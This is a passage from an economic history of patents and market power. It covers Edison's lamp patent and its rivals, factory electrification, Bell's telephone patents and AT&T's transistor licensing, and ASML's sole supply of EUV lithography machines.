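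The trial court ruled for Edison in July 1891, but the defendant could go on selling lamps during its appeal if it kept accounts of the sales. The appeal court upheld the ruling on 4 October 1892. General Electric (GE), created by a merger earlier that year, now owned the patent and refused to license competitors. By February 1893 it had obtained injunctions against several other manufacturers, including Westinghouse.

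The patent then had less than two years left. US patents normally lasted seventeen years, but the law at the time cut this one short because Edison had already patented the lamp abroad.

### Westinghouse's stopper lamp

George Westinghouse's company quickly needed a lamp that did not infringe Edison's patent. It had won the contract to light the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago with a bid of $399,000, against $554,000 from the Edison side, according to the Illinois State Museum's *19th Century Light Bulbs*. Westinghouse applied for a patent on an improved lamp in August 1892, before the appeal court ruled, and his company put the lamp on sale two days after the ruling.

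The new lamp had a two-part bulb instead of a one-piece glass enclosure. The wires ran through a separate stopper fitted into the neck. The idea came from a lamp by William Sawyer and Albon Man that predated Edison's patent. Westinghouse's engineers built machines to grind the stoppers precisely and made about 250,000 lamps for the fair. Calisphere reports that trials had shown the lamp would not last long but would be adequate until Edison's patent expired.

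The stopper lamp worked best for about 250 hours, a quarter of the life of Edison's lamp. Two things made this less of a drawback. Electricity cost more than ten times as much as the lamp that used it, and Westinghouse gave a rebate on burned-out lamps because it could fit them with new filaments. The rebate cut the price of a replacement to 17 cents in January 1893, when a GE lamp cost about 50 cents.

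Suppose a customer needs 1,000 hours of light and pays $5 for the electricity with a GE lamp. Four Westinghouse replacements cost 68 cents, 18 cents more than one GE lamp, but the customer recovers the difference if they use 4% less electricity. Westinghouse also owned the patent on "flashing", a treatment that deposited extra carbon on the filament and made it over 30% more efficient. GE could not use flashing until that patent expired in 1893.

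Other firms tried to design around other parts of Edison's claim, with mixed results. The Beacon company of Massachusetts lost in court in February 1893 and then introduced a lamp whose wires passed through cement. Edward Pollard replaced the wires with powdered silver fused into the glass, but a court ruled in 1894 that the silver was still a conductor passing through glass. John Waring filled his bulbs with bromine and argued that they contained no vacuum. He also lost, because he had pumped out the air before adding the bromine.

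### Did the patent hold rivals back?

Katznelson and Howells studied these efforts by collecting 392 US electric-lamp patents filed between 1830 and 1899. They compared the lamps described in them with Edison's claims and classed 103 patents from other inventors as designs that did not use his invention. Filings of such designs rose after the 1891 ruling, and rose about three times as fast after the appeal. Katznelson's summary, *Thomas Edison and the Consumer Welfare Benefits of Patent Enforcement* (IPWatchdog, 2021), gives an average of three such filings a year before enforcement and 17 a year during it.

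Their target was a well-known argument by the legal scholar Robert Merges and the economist Richard Nelson, who held that Edison's patent had suppressed competition and slowed invention. Merges and Nelson relied on Arthur Bright's 1949 history of the lamp industry. The two sides describe the same few years very differently:

| | Merges and Nelson | Katznelson and Howells |
|---|---|---|
| GE's share of lamp sales | Rose from 40% to 75% | About half, with a peak of 52% in 1893 |
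| Manufacturers | New entrants fell from 26 in 1892 to 8 in 1894 | Active firms almost doubled |
| Price of a lamp | Fell more slowly until the patent expired | Fell from about 60 cents to 20 |
| Invention | Slowed considerably | 72 patent filings in the 41 months after the 1891 ruling, and 20 in the 41 months after expiry |

Katznelson and Howells have better evidence on market share than Bright, who gave no source for his figure of 75% for GE. Their estimates come from yearly sales, although GE staff compiled GE's sales figures. They also point out that each manufacturer's lamps fitted only its own sockets. To reach 75%, GE would have had to persuade customers to replace over a million sockets, and then lose those customers by 1896, when Bright himself put its share at about half.

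The figures on entry do not conflict, since the number of firms can keep rising while fewer new ones enter. But many of the 26 firms that entered in 1892 may have done so before the October ruling, in which case the injunctions did not prompt them to enter.

GE cut the price of a standard lamp three times in 1893, to 52½ cents in February and 32½ cents by December, and its rivals were often cheaper. This is hard to reconcile with one firm controlling the market. But the financial panic of 1893 also reduced demand, so the price cuts do not show that enforcing the patent lowered prices, which is what Katznelson and Howells suggest. Without the patent, Westinghouse could have sold an all-glass lamp with its own, better filament, and that lamp might have been cheaper still.

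The patent filings can support either side. They show that firms worked hard to get around Edison's claim, and some of the results proved useful later. In January 1893 Alexander de Lodyguine, working for Westinghouse, applied to patent filaments coated with various metals, including tungsten, which eventually replaced carbon. But Westinghouse's main way around the patent was a lamp that customers largely stopped using after 1894, so some of this effort went into solving a problem that existed only because of the patent.

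The Edison and Swan company had much firmer control in Britain, where it owned the patents on both Edison's lamp and flashing. In the United States, the equivalent patents belonged to competing firms. A British trade journal predicted in 1892 that the company would face no real competition until another of its patents expired in 1894. Katznelson and Howells attribute part of the company's strength to an 1882 law that had ruined many other electric companies, and they count 14 British lamp makers in 1891. Still, the combination of patents seems to have protected the company better than Edison's patent alone protected GE.

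### Mergers, alternating current and the 1896 agreement

GE's position in the United States rested on much more than Edison's patent. GE was formed when Edison General Electric merged with Thomson-Houston, a rival maker of lighting and railway equipment. The historian Bernard Carlson, whom Katznelson and Howells cite, denies that the lamp patent explains the merger, since Thomson-Houston had also found ways around it. The combined company had factories, engineers, a sales force and many customers whose sockets took only its lamps, and it kept these complementary assets after the patent expired in 1894.

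GE also needed Thomson-Houston's experience with alternating current. Edison's power stations supplied direct current, which flows in one direction, at about 110 volts. Losses in the wires made it uneconomic to serve customers much more than a mile away. Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, which allows a device called a transformer to raise or lower its voltage. At ten times the voltage, a line carries the same power with a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much power in the same wires. A station could therefore send power many miles at high voltage, and a transformer near the customer would lower the voltage to a safe level.

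Westinghouse began selling alternating-current systems in 1886. Edison could not use his lamp patent to stop it, because the patent covered a lamp and not the system that supplied the current, so he campaigned against alternating current as dangerous. Millions of visitors saw Westinghouse's system at the Chicago fair, and in 1895 a large plant at Niagara Falls began generating alternating current with Westinghouse machines. GE built the line that carried the plant's power to Buffalo, over twenty miles away.

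No single firm controlled alternating current either. Westinghouse had bought Nikola Tesla's patents on alternating-current motors, while GE held important patents on electric railways. Each could block the other's products, and both were spending heavily on lawsuits. In March 1896 they agreed to share most of their patents for fifteen years. They valued GE's contribution at 62.5% of the total and Westinghouse's at 37.5%, and a firm that used more than its share paid the other a royalty.

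The two companies went on competing for orders, but a newcomer now faced both sets of patents. The same year, GE organised an association of lamp manufacturers, with ten independent members, to keep lamp prices up. GE could no longer exclude rivals from making carbon lamps and was trying to get some of the benefit of exclusion by agreement with them.

GE later regained that power with a better lamp, and forty years after Edison's invention it controlled the lamp market more tightly than it had under his patent. It acquired or developed the main patents on tungsten filaments, and the courts upheld them. In 1921 GE made 69% of US lamp sales by value, and firms with a GE licence made another 24%.

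### Why factories were slow to change

Factories could buy electric motors from competing manufacturers throughout the 1890s, yet few did. The economic historian David (1990) reports that motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, and that their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Devine (1983) puts their share in 1929 at about 78%. Total factory power also more than quadrupled in those thirty years, so motor capacity rose from under half a million horsepower to about 34 million.

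The delay had much to do with how factories were built. In a typical factory, a steam engine turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole floor.

The first factories to adopt electricity usually kept their shafts and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. A mill gained little from this change unless it could bring in cheap power from a distant river, as Taftville did. According to an 1891 lecture cited by Devine, electricity was cheaper for small users but steam was cheaper for large ones. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, argues that where steam was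 already established, electricity had to do something that steam could not easily do.

It did so once engineers stopped treating the motor as a substitute for the steam engine. They first gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and later put a motor on every machine. A worker could then run one machine without turning the rest. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and new buildings no longer needed heavy frames to support the shafts. But these gains often required a new factory. David argues that owners with serviceable steam-powered plants had little reason to scrap them, which delayed much of the benefit until they built new ones.

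The benefit seems to have arrived in the 1920s. According to Devine's figures, US manufacturing output rose by 64% between 1919 and 1929, while hours worked fell by 5%. Output per hour grew by 72% in those ten years, compared with 28% in the previous twenty. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling since 1879, rose by about half. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the change to the new kind of electrified factory. The timing fits, and productivity growth sped up in nearly every branch of manufacturing at once, as one would expect from a shared cause. But manufacturers were also adopting assembly lines and other new methods, so electricity cannot account for the whole gain.

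At 1919 productivity, the goods made in 1929 would have taken 72% more hours of work. Most of whatever electricity contributed to that saving probably went to its users. Boulton and Watt had charged for the coal their engines saved, but a motor maker had no practical way to charge for saved labor, because the savings depended on how each factory rearranged its work and a manager who disliked one maker's price could go to another. Competition among factories also passed part of the gain on to their customers.

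### Monopolies without an owner

The companies that supplied electricity did become monopolies, one town or district at a time. A second supplier had to run its own wires down the same streets. In the simple model of entry used earlier, a second network is worth building only if it costs less than a quarter of what customers spend. A single town was often too small for two networks, even though the national market for lamps was large enough for dozens of manufacturers.

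Large stations also made better use of their generators. Devine notes that Edison's company encouraged customers to buy motors because factories used power by day and lamps used it at night. If the motors and the lamps each need 100 kilowatts, but at different hours, one company can serve both with 100 kilowatts of generators, while two separate companies would need 200 in total.

Many cities at first let several electric companies compete, and the companies then merged or bought one another out. In Chicago, Edison's former secretary Samuel Insull bought most of his competitors. In 1898 he urged the industry to accept state control of its prices in return for protection from competition. Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions power over electric companies in 1907, and most other states followed. A commission typically set prices that covered a company's costs and a reasonable return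 on its investment, and required the company to serve everyone in its area.

A local electric company had exclusive control over public supply in its territory, usually for much longer than a patent would have lasted. It could not stop a factory from installing its own generator, and it did not control who made motors or how customers used them.

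## Bell's telephone patents and the licensing of the transistor

Alexander Graham Bell's company controlled the American telephone far more firmly than Edison's company controlled the electric lamp. Bell obtained his two main patents in March 1876 and January 1877. The company's one serious competitor gave up in 1879, and no other established itself until the patents expired in 1893 and 1894. About seventy years after the first patent, researchers at the same business, by then called AT&T, invented the transistor, which the company licensed widely for a standard fee.

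### How the telephone worked

A telegraph switches a current on and off, which is enough for dots and dashes but not for speech. A voice makes the density of the air rise and fall continuously, in a pattern that differs from sound to sound. In *Telephone Cases*, the Supreme Court's 1888 opinion on the patents, Chief Justice Waite explained that Bell had discovered how to make the strength of an unbroken current vary exactly as the density of the air did. A receiver at the other end turned the variations back into sound.

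Bell described two ways to vary the current. In the magneto method, the voice moved a piece of metal near an electromagnet, which induced a varying current in the wire. In the variable-resistance method, a battery supplied the current and the voice changed the resistance of the circuit. If the battery gives 10 volts and the voice swings the resistance between 90 and 110 ohms, the current swings between about 0.11 and 0.09 amperes. Variable resistance could transmit louder speech because the battery, rather than the speaker's voice, supplied the power. Bell preferred the magneto method when he applied for his patent, but variable resistance worked better.

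The fifth claim of the 1876 patent covered the method and apparatus for transmitting "vocal or other sounds" by a current that varied in this way. The 1877 patent covered improvements to the instruments. In an infringement suit before Judge Wallace, the company relied on the fifth claim of the 1876 patent and four claims of the 1877 patent.

### Western Union's withdrawal

Western Union, which dominated the telegraph, entered the telephone business within two years of Bell's first patent. It had much more money than Bell's small company, as well as wires and offices across the country. It also controlled telephone patents by other inventors, including Thomas Edison, whose carbon transmitter used variable resistance and carried speech better than Bell's instrument. Western Union needed Bell's process and Bell's company wanted a better transmitter, so each could block the other.

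Bell's company sued one of Western Union's agents, Peter Dowd, in 1878. The two companies settled in November 1879, before the court ruled. Western Union left the telephone business, sold its telephone exchanges to Bell's company and let it use Western Union's telephone patents. In return, Bell's company agreed to stay out of the telegraph business and to pay Western Union 20% of its telephone rentals for seventeen years.

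Western Union's own lawyer had concluded that Bell would probably win, and the company was also defending its telegraph business against the financier Jay Gould. The United States had only about 50,000 telephones in 1880, so the telephone must have looked like a small business to give up. If Western Union had foreseen how large the business would become, it might have let the case go to judgment.

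Bell's company now had no large rival, and it won hundreds of suits against smaller ones. It rented out telephones and never sold them. It also gave local companies exclusive territories in return for some of their shares, so by the time the patents expired it partly owned the exchanges in most large cities.

### Why Bell's claim survived and Morse's did not

Samuel Morse, the telegraph inventor, had claimed even more than Bell. The first seven claims of his patent covered the machinery and methods he described. In the eighth, he said he did not want to limit himself to that machinery. He claimed any use of electromagnetism, "however developed", for printing characters at a distance.

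In *O'Reilly v. Morse*, a case from its 1853 term, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Morse's first seven claims and rejected the eighth as too broad. Under the eighth claim, anyone who later found a simpler way to write at a distance with electricity would have needed Morse's permission, even if they used nothing he had described. An inventor could patent a way of producing a result but not the result itself, a rule that today also limits patents on software and AI methods. Savery's patent on raising water by fire would presumably have failed this test.

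Bell's opponents argued that his fifth claim had the same fault, because it amounted to claiming "speech transmission by transmitting it". Waite disagreed. He reasoned that Bell had claimed a current in a particular condition, not every use of electricity to carry speech, and had explained how to put the current into that condition.

Waite accepted that there might be no other way to send speech by electricity, in which case the patent would in practice give Bell exclusive use of electricity for that purpose. He thought this only showed how important the discovery was. Rivals could invent new transmitters and receivers, but all of these devices needed Bell's kind of current. Edison's lamp claim had been easier to avoid because it listed several parts, and a rival could leave one out.

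Amos Dolbear built a telephone that worked slightly differently from Bell's. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Horace Gray, American Bell Telephone Co. v. Dolbear (1883)*, Gray accepted in his 1883 opinion that "you cannot patent a principle". Dolbear still lost the case, and he lost again in the Supreme Court.

The opponents also pointed out that Bell had not yet sent clearly intelligible speech when he applied for the patent. Waite agreed, but held that this did not matter because a skilled mechanic could build a working telephone by following the patent. He also rejected the argument that the German inventor Philipp Reis had been first. Reis had reproduced musical tones by electricity but conceded that his apparatus could not reproduce speech clearly.

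Bell nevertheless won by only four votes to three. The dissenting justices believed that Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic, had made a telephone before Bell. One more vote for Drawbaugh could have ended the monopoly five years early.

### The independent companies

Independent telephone companies began to appear as soon as the patents expired. More than 6,000 had gone into business by about 1904, and by 1907 they had roughly half of the country's telephones.

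The total number of telephones grew about 7% a year from 1885 to 1893, from about 156,000 to 266,000, and then roughly 25% a year to reach about 6.1 million in 1907. Between 1893 and 1907, the United States went from one telephone for every 250 people to one for every 14. This is better evidence that a patent had held back a technology than the counts of steam engines are, because steady growth could explain the rise in engine building after 1733 but not a jump from 7% to 25%. Better switchboards and a recovering economy also contributed, but the independents installed about half of the telephones.

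Bell's average revenue per telephone also fell by roughly half between the mid-1890s and 1907. Part of the decline came from serving smaller towns and from selling more party lines, which several households shared at a lower price. Competition probably caused the rest, since Bell often cut its rates when an independent company opened in the same city.

Rural areas gained most when the patents expired. Bell's companies had concentrated on business customers in cities while the patents were in force. Independent companies now built exchanges in small towns, especially in the Midwest, and farmers formed cooperatives that strung their own wires, sometimes along existing fences. By 1920, about 39% of American farms had a telephone, slightly more than the share of all households.

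Bell's manufacturing company, Western Electric, did not sell to the independents, so new manufacturers appeared to supply them. Independents were also the first to adopt the automatic exchange, which connected calls without an operator. Almon Strowger, an undertaker, had patented it in 1891. Bell's companies began installing automatic exchanges widely only after the First World War.

### Why the size of a network matters

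A telephone is more useful when it can reach more people. Economists call this a network effect, and it can protect a large company without any patent. Suppose a town has 1,000 telephones, 900 on Bell's exchange and 100 on an independent company's, with no line between the two exchanges. A Bell customer can call 899 other people and an independent's customer only 99. The independent would have to charge much less to attract anyone, even if its equipment and costs matched Bell's.

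The number of possible conversations shows what customers as a group lose when exchanges do not connect. A network of n telephones contains

n(n − 1)/2

pairs. One exchange with all 1,000 telephones has 499,500 pairs. Two separate exchanges with 500 each have 249,500 between them, so half of the possible conversations cannot take place. In cities with two companies, many businesses paid for a telephone from each.

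A second telephone company has a worse product than the first until enough people have joined its network. The simple model of entry used earlier leaves this problem out, because its firms all sell the same product.

This did not stop the independents in the 1890s, because Bell's network was still small. Many towns had no Bell exchange, and most people wanted to make local calls, to neighbours, shops and the doctor. An independent that signed up most of a small town had the more useful network there. Bell's high prices under the patents had limited its number of customers, so it had a weaker network effect to rely on after the patents expired.

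### How AT&T regained control

Long-distance calls changed the comparison, because customers in small towns could now gain from connecting to a national network. Bell's company had set up AT&T in 1885 to build long-distance lines, and it made AT&T the parent of the whole group in 1899. Callers in New York could reach Chicago from 1892 and San Francisco from 1915. AT&T also bought patents on the loading coil, which reduced signal loss along a wire, and the vacuum-tube amplifier, both of which extended the range of its lines. The independents never built a national network of comparable quality.

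AT&T refused to connect its long-distance lines to independents that competed with its own local companies, so those independents' customers could not use the best lines to distant cities. AT&T did make agreements with many independents that had no Bell competitor in their area, which gave those companies a reason not to join the others in building an alternative.

AT&T also bought competitors. Bankers led by J. P. Morgan gained control of the company in 1907 and brought back a former head, Theodore Vail, as president. Vail argued that the country needed a single interconnected telephone system, and AT&T bought many independent telephone companies and a controlling stake in Western Union.

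In December 1913, under threat of an antitrust suit, AT&T agreed to sell its stake in Western Union, to open its long-distance lines to the independents, and not to buy more competing companies without federal approval. Access to the long-distance lines removed much of the network disadvantage for an independent that already had its own territory, but the agreement did not require AT&T's local exchanges to connect calls with a rival in the same town. In 1921, Congress allowed telephone companies in the same area to merge if federal regulators agreed, and regulators approved nearly all the mergers AT&T requested. State commissions increasingly regulated telephone rates as they did electricity rates, and many preferred a single company in each town.

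For most of the twentieth century, AT&T provided the only long-distance service in the country, the only local service for 80% of the population and almost all of the equipment, according to the U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Equipment Research and Manufacturing Act of 1990* (1990). The patents had given Bell's company about fourteen years without a large rival. Its second period of dominance lasted about five times as long, much of it with the government's approval.

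### The transistor licences of 1952

AT&T's research company, Bell Laboratories, made the first working transistor in 1947. A transistor switches or amplifies an electric current. Vacuum tubes already did both, but transistors were smaller, more reliable and used less power. They made new products practical, such as pocket radios and compact computers.

AT&T had a patent on the transistor, a general-purpose technology, and could have kept it for its own use. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), an antitrust suit gave it reason to be careful. In January 1949, the US government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric and split Western Electric into three companies. The government accused the two companies of monopolising telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license patents. AT&T's local companies bought all their equipment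 from Western Electric, which made more than 90% of the country's supply.

High prices for transistor licences would have drawn attention to AT&T's power while the lawsuit was under way. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) reports that some AT&T engineers also favoured licensing because they expected outside companies to make transistors better and cheaper, which would benefit AT&T as a large user. Because both motives favoured licensing, it is hard to say whether AT&T would have licensed as freely without the lawsuit.

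In 1952 any company could obtain a transistor licence for a non-refundable payment of $25,000, which counted towards later royalties. The royalty was 5% of a transistor's selling price in 1950, and AT&T cut it to 2% in 1953. The initial payment covered the royalties on $500,000 of sales at the 5% rate and $1.25 million at 2%. AT&T charged no royalty on transistors for hearing aids, in memory of Alexander Graham Bell's work with deaf people.

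AT&T also taught its licensees how to make transistors. It first held a meeting in September 1951 for people working on military uses. In April 1952, more than 100 representatives of almost 40 companies attended a nine-day course on theory and manufacturing, and over 30 companies then took licences. Bell Laboratories published the course material in books that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook". Boulton and Watt, by contrast, had refused for years to license the condenser to other engineers.

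### What the licences changed

Nagler and colleagues measured the effect of the licences by counting how often later patents from other companies cited Bell's transistor patents. Inventors are supposed to cite the patents they build on, so citations give a rough count of the later inventions based on a patent. The researchers compared 72 transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technical class that had received the same number of citations before 1952.

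The two groups had received similar numbers of citations before the 1952 course, but the transistor patents received many more afterwards. The study made the same comparison for Bell's other patents, which a 1956 antitrust settlement opened to everyone without royalties. The table gives each increase as a percentage of the average number of citations to the comparison patents.

| Citations from later patents | Transistor patents after 1952 | Other Bell patents after 1956 |
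|---|---|---|
| All fields | +136% | +17% |
| Same field as the Bell patent | +156% | +30% |
| Different field | +117% | +5%, possibly by chance |

Inventors in other fields responded strongly to the transistor licences but hardly at all to the opening of Bell's ordinary patents, as one would expect if the transistor was a general-purpose technology.

The training helped but was not essential. Citations from companies that had attended the meetings rose about sixfold relative to the comparison average, while citations from everyone else roughly doubled. But few companies had attended, and about two thirds of the additional citations came from companies that had not. Citations did not rise further when royalties dropped to zero in 1956, so being able to get a licence seems to have mattered more than its price.

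The main weakness of this evidence is that no other patent of the time was much like the transistor's. Inventors might have rushed to use the transistor in the 1950s even without the licences, as it became easier to manufacture. Nagler and colleagues tried to address this by comparing how often different groups cited the same transistor patents. Citations from outside telecommunications rose sharply, while those from inside it, and from large companies that already exchanged licences with Bell, rose much less or not at all. The comparison with the large companies is more persuasive, since they knew just as well how promising the transistor was. Even so, the study cannot show whether the licences led to more inventions or only to earlier ones.

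### The licensees that overtook AT&T

The best-known licensees were small companies at the time. Masaru Ibuka, a co-founder of Sony, sought a licence in 1953, when the company was struggling to survive. By 1957 Sony had introduced a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units. Texas Instruments hired Gordon Teal, a Bell researcher who had found a way to make better transistors, and sold the first commercial silicon transistors in 1954. The first American pocket radio also used Texas Instruments transistors.

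Centralab, another licensee, sent its engineer Jack Kilby to Bell's course. Kilby later moved to Texas Instruments and became one of the inventors of the integrated circuit. An integrated circuit puts many components on a single piece of semiconductor. William Shockley, one of the transistor's three inventors, left Bell and started a company in California in 1956. Several of his employees soon left to found Fairchild Semiconductor, and two of them later founded Intel.

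AT&T kept inventing. In 1959 two Bell researchers, Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng, invented a type of transistor that has since become the most widely manufactured device in history. But other companies built the chip industry around it. The 1956 settlement kept AT&T out of the commercial market for transistors, so these companies did not have to compete with it there.

### The 1956 decree

The antitrust suit lasted seven years. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, lobbied against breaking up AT&T. In 1954 AT&T offered to license all its patents if it could keep Western Electric, and the government largely accepted.

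The court approved the settlement in January 1956 as a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. AT&T had to license all its existing patents without royalties to anyone who asked, except General Electric, Westinghouse and the radio manufacturer RCA, which already exchanged licences with it. It could charge only reasonable royalties on later patents. The decree also barred AT&T from any business other than telecommunications.

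The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. More than half of them had their main use outside telecommunications. Investors do not seem to have thought AT&T had lost much. Its shares had gained about 11% relative to other large companies in early 1954, as the outline of the settlement took shape, and they did not fall when the decree took effect. Keeping Western Electric was apparently worth more to AT&T than the power to refuse licences.

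Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect on later inventions in much the same way as the transistor study. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other companies by year of publication, technical class and citations before 1949, when the suit began. They then compared how citations to the two groups changed:

- The comparison patents received an average of 0.183 citations a year from 1949 to 1954. They received 0.119 from 1955 to 1960, a decline of 0.064, because older patents attract fewer citations.
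- Bell's patents received 0.179 a year in the earlier period. With the same decline, they would have received 0.115 in the later one.
- They actually received 0.135, which is 0.020, or 17%, more than expected.

The increase in citations began in 1955, a year before the decree, but by then AT&T had offered to license its patents and newspapers had reported the negotiations. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations from individual inventors and small, young companies rose by 32%, while those from larger or older companies rose by about 6%. Before the decree, AT&T often gave better terms to companies that could offer it patents in return, and start-ups had few patents.

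The free licences seem to account for most of the increase in invention, although the decree also promised other companies that AT&T would never enter their markets, which could have encouraged invention by itself. If that promise had been the main cause, General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA should have benefited too, but their citations to Bell's patents did not rise. However, large companies may have worried less than start-ups about competition from AT&T.

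A second test in the study is less convincing. It found that other companies filed about 25% more patents from 1955 to 1960 in narrow technical categories containing at least one of the opened patents than in similar categories without one. But the categories with Bell patents were much more active from the start, and the gap between the two groups began to widen in 1953, so some of the increase might have happened without the decree.

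### Why telecommunications was the exception

Almost all of the additional citations came from outside telecommunications, in fields such as measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), the later journal version of the study, also found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

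The government had brought the case to open the market for telephone equipment, but free patents were of little use to manufacturers without customers. The decree left the customers, the complementary asset that competitors lacked, with AT&T. AT&T's local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A witness told Congress that it was "rather a useless thing" to be allowed to make a product without a market for it.

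Competitors gained access to AT&T's network only when the authorities forced the company to connect them. In 1971 regulators required it to connect MCI, which carried long-distance calls by microwave radio. The government sued again in 1974, on much the same grounds as in 1949. This time the case led to the break-up of AT&T in 1984, ninety years after Bell's second patent expired. The local companies, now independent of Western Electric, could buy equipment from other manufacturers.

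## Extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technology with one supplier

AT&T licensed the transistor to any company that could pay $25,000. The most advanced chips now hold billions of transistors, and making them requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. The Dutch manufacturer ASML is the sole supplier of these machines and has had no competitor since 2011.

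EUV lithography is an input to a general-purpose technology, since the chips it helps make go into phones, cars, weapons and AI data centres. Only a handful of chipmakers use the technique, so it is not a general-purpose technology itself.

### How the machine works

Lithography resembles developing a photograph. Light carries a circuit pattern from a master plate, called a mask, to a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Chipmakers repeat this dozens of times for each chip. The finest line they can print in one exposure is roughly

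0.3 × λ / NA.

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the previous generation, use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives lines of about 43 nanometres. EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, which gives lines of about 12 nanometres. A newer "High-NA" version has an NA of 0.55, which gives lines of about 7 nanometres.

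A chipmaker can print finer lines with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and causes more defects. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) cites ASML's estimate that a job that takes nine steps with EUV takes 34 with DUV.

An EUV machine produces and uses its light in three stages:

1. A generator releases 50,000 tiny droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber.
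2. A laser hits each droplet twice and turns it into a plasma, which gives off EUV light.
3. Mirrors direct the light onto the mask, and more mirrors shrink the reflected pattern onto the wafer.

The machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses because air and glass absorb EUV light. Even the best mirrors absorb about 30% of the light at each reflection, so only about 3% (0.7¹⁰) is left after ten. The light source therefore has to be very powerful. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own account, reports that a factory rate of 125 wafers an hour required 250 watts, and that customers publicly attacked the company for missing its targets.

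The finished machine weighs about 180 tons and contains 100,000 parts from some 5,000 suppliers. ASML reportedly makes only 15% of it.

### From American laboratories to a Dutch company

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first EUV images in 1986, but his audience did not believe him. Bell Laboratories and the US national laboratories took up the idea. DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $1 billion on advanced lithography between 1991 and 2005.

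When the US Department of Energy stopped funding its laboratories' EUV programme in the 1990s, Intel organised a group of companies to take over the funding. The group, EUV LLC, committed $250 million in 1997 and received the rights to the resulting inventions. SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita* describes its members as long-time competitors who feared that chips would otherwise stop improving.

The US government would not let EUV LLC license its inventions to Japanese lithography companies. It let ASML join in 1999, after ASML promised to build an American factory and to buy 55% of its components in the United States. EUV LLC's former head later wrote that the early failure to foresee the ban on Japanese licences had "prevented the development of a robust competitive environment".

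Japan's Nikon and Canon had led world lithography sales in the mid-1990s. The ban hurt them, but they had also backed other methods, with Canon working on X-rays and Nikon on electron beams. These were reasonable choices, since an industry task force ranked EUV last of four candidates in 1997. ASML had an electron-beam project too, but closed it in 2001, four years before Nikon gave up on its own. Also in 2001, ASML bought the last American lithography company, Intel's usual supplier, and became the largest in the industry. Canon dropped out of EUV in 2009, and Nikon followed in 2011 as development costs kept rising.

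ASML's own progress was slow. In 2001 it assigned a small team to build a prototype. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV". ASML shipped its first two prototypes in 2006 and its first production model in 2013. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, thirteen years later than the head of ASML's programme had once forecast.

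The price rose as well. ASML and Nikon quoted $15–20 million per machine in 2001, and a pre-production model cost $120 million in 2010. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each. DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026) reports 44 deliveries of the standard EUV machine in 2025 and a forecast of about 65 for 2026.

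### Patents and customers' money

Patents explain little of ASML's position. In the best-known patent lawsuit of the period, Nikon sued ASML, and in 2004 ASML and its optics supplier Zeiss paid $145 million to settle. EUV LLC's patents probably mattered more, because Nikon and Canon could not get licences. But patents last about twenty years from filing, so most of those from EUV LLC's research, which ended in the early 2000s, should have expired by now, and no second supplier has appeared.

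Customers did more to keep ASML developing EUV. By 2012 the company was short of cash, and its three most important customers bought shares in it and helped pay for its research. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC committed $1 billion each. Intel had earlier tried to keep a second supplier working on EUV. In 2003 it bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to get Nikon to commit to the technology. By 2012 Nikon had withdrawn, which left ASML as the only EUV developer to support.

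### What the entry formula gives

In the simple entry model used earlier, the number of firms is about √(S/F), where S is what buyers spend and F is the cost of entry. F comes to roughly $10 billion if we add DARPA's $1 billion, EUV LLC's $250 million, the customers' $6 billion and the $2.5 billion that ASML offered for Cymer, its light-source supplier. This total is crude because part of the customers' money only bought shares, DARPA also funded other methods, and most of what ASML and Zeiss spent themselves is missing.

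Suppose that in 2011 Nikon expected chipmakers to buy twenty machines a year for ten years at $120 million each. S would be $24 billion, and √(24/10) is about 1.5, so the market would have had room for only one firm. A second supplier could expect to earn a quarter of S, or $6 billion, which would not have covered its costs. Nikon had already spent some of the money, so it had less left to spend, but it was behind ASML and might have had nothing to sell.

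The market is now much larger. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* reports EUV system sales of €11.6 billion for 2025. Ten years at that rate would bring S to €116 billion. If we treat euros and dollars as equal, √(116/10) is about 3.4, so the formula gives three suppliers, but there is only one.

Part of the explanation is delay, which the formula ignores. An entrant might spend ten years on development before it sold anything. If it then won a quarter of the 2025 market, it would take in €2.9 billion a year. For investors who want a 10% return, that income in years 11 to 20 is worth about €7 billion at the start. The €10 billion cost, spread evenly over the first ten years, is worth about €6 billion on the same basis. The difference of about €1 billion would have to compensate investors for the risk of complete failure.

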